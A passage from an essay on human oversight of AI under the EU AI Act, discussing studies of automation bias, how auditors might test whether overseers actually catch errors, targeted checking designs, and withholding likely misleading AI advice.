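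The experiments support Green most strongly for errors that look plausible in a single case, like the biased pneumonia predictions. Oversight did help with knee scans, where clinicians caught most of the AI's mistakes, and the clinicians and AI together were more accurate than either was alone. Bauer gives a reason to expect this protection to weaken. When a system works well, overseers rarely need to step in, so they lose the ability to do so. A regulator can check that a company has appointed and trained an overseer, but can't see whether that person could still catch a fault.

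Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, consider how to test for the oversight that Article 14 of the AI Act requires. An auditor could use a checklist, asking, for example, whether the overseer has had training and whether there is a stop button. This is cheap, but a company could satisfy every item and still have an overseer who notices nothing. Alternatively, the auditor could have overseers watch the system for a set time and measure whether they detect wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and correctly choose which decisions to override.

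Langer and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are expensive, require expertise in psychology and may not carry over from one workplace to another. How often to repeat them, for example after an update or a change of staff, is also unclear. They suggest combining the two approaches by running an experiment when the checklist result is unclear. That seems too lenient for systems that can do serious harm, because a checklist result can be clear but wrong. Langer and colleagues disagree with Green less than it first appears, since both want evidence that oversight works. A test would show which overseers can do the job, and a failed test would be a reason not to use the system.

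Another option is to change the overseer's task. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which participants oversaw an AI that graded students' tests. Most began by grading every test themselves and comparing the results, which saves no work. They were more positive about targeted checks, such as looking for points the AI had awarded unjustly, or reviewing borderline grades and tests with full marks, no marks or unusual answers. The workshops recorded participants' preferences, not how many errors they found. Targeted checks will also miss unexpected kinds of error, so overseers need to audit a random sample as well.

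The overseer's task also becomes easier if the system withholds advice that is likely to mislead. In the knee study, the researchers found a range of scores in which the AI misled clinicians more often than it corrected them. They estimated that hiding the AI's diagnosis in that range would have reduced automation bias by 41.7 per cent. They calculated this from the same readings that had revealed the range, so the benefit for new patients would probably be smaller. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) studies the same idea for predictions that are less accurate for some groups of patients, and reports that withholding poor predictions can improve the joint performance of people and AI. The approach works only for faults that the developers can predict, so clinicians will still see the model's advice if it becomes confidently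 wrong after launch.

Testing and redesign will help little if overseers have a reason not to act. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could override every recommendation, and they had been told about the bias, but their pay depended on choosing applicants who performed well. A realistic test of oversight would therefore keep the overseers' normal workload, targets and managers in place, and record both whether they spot the fault and whether they stop the system.
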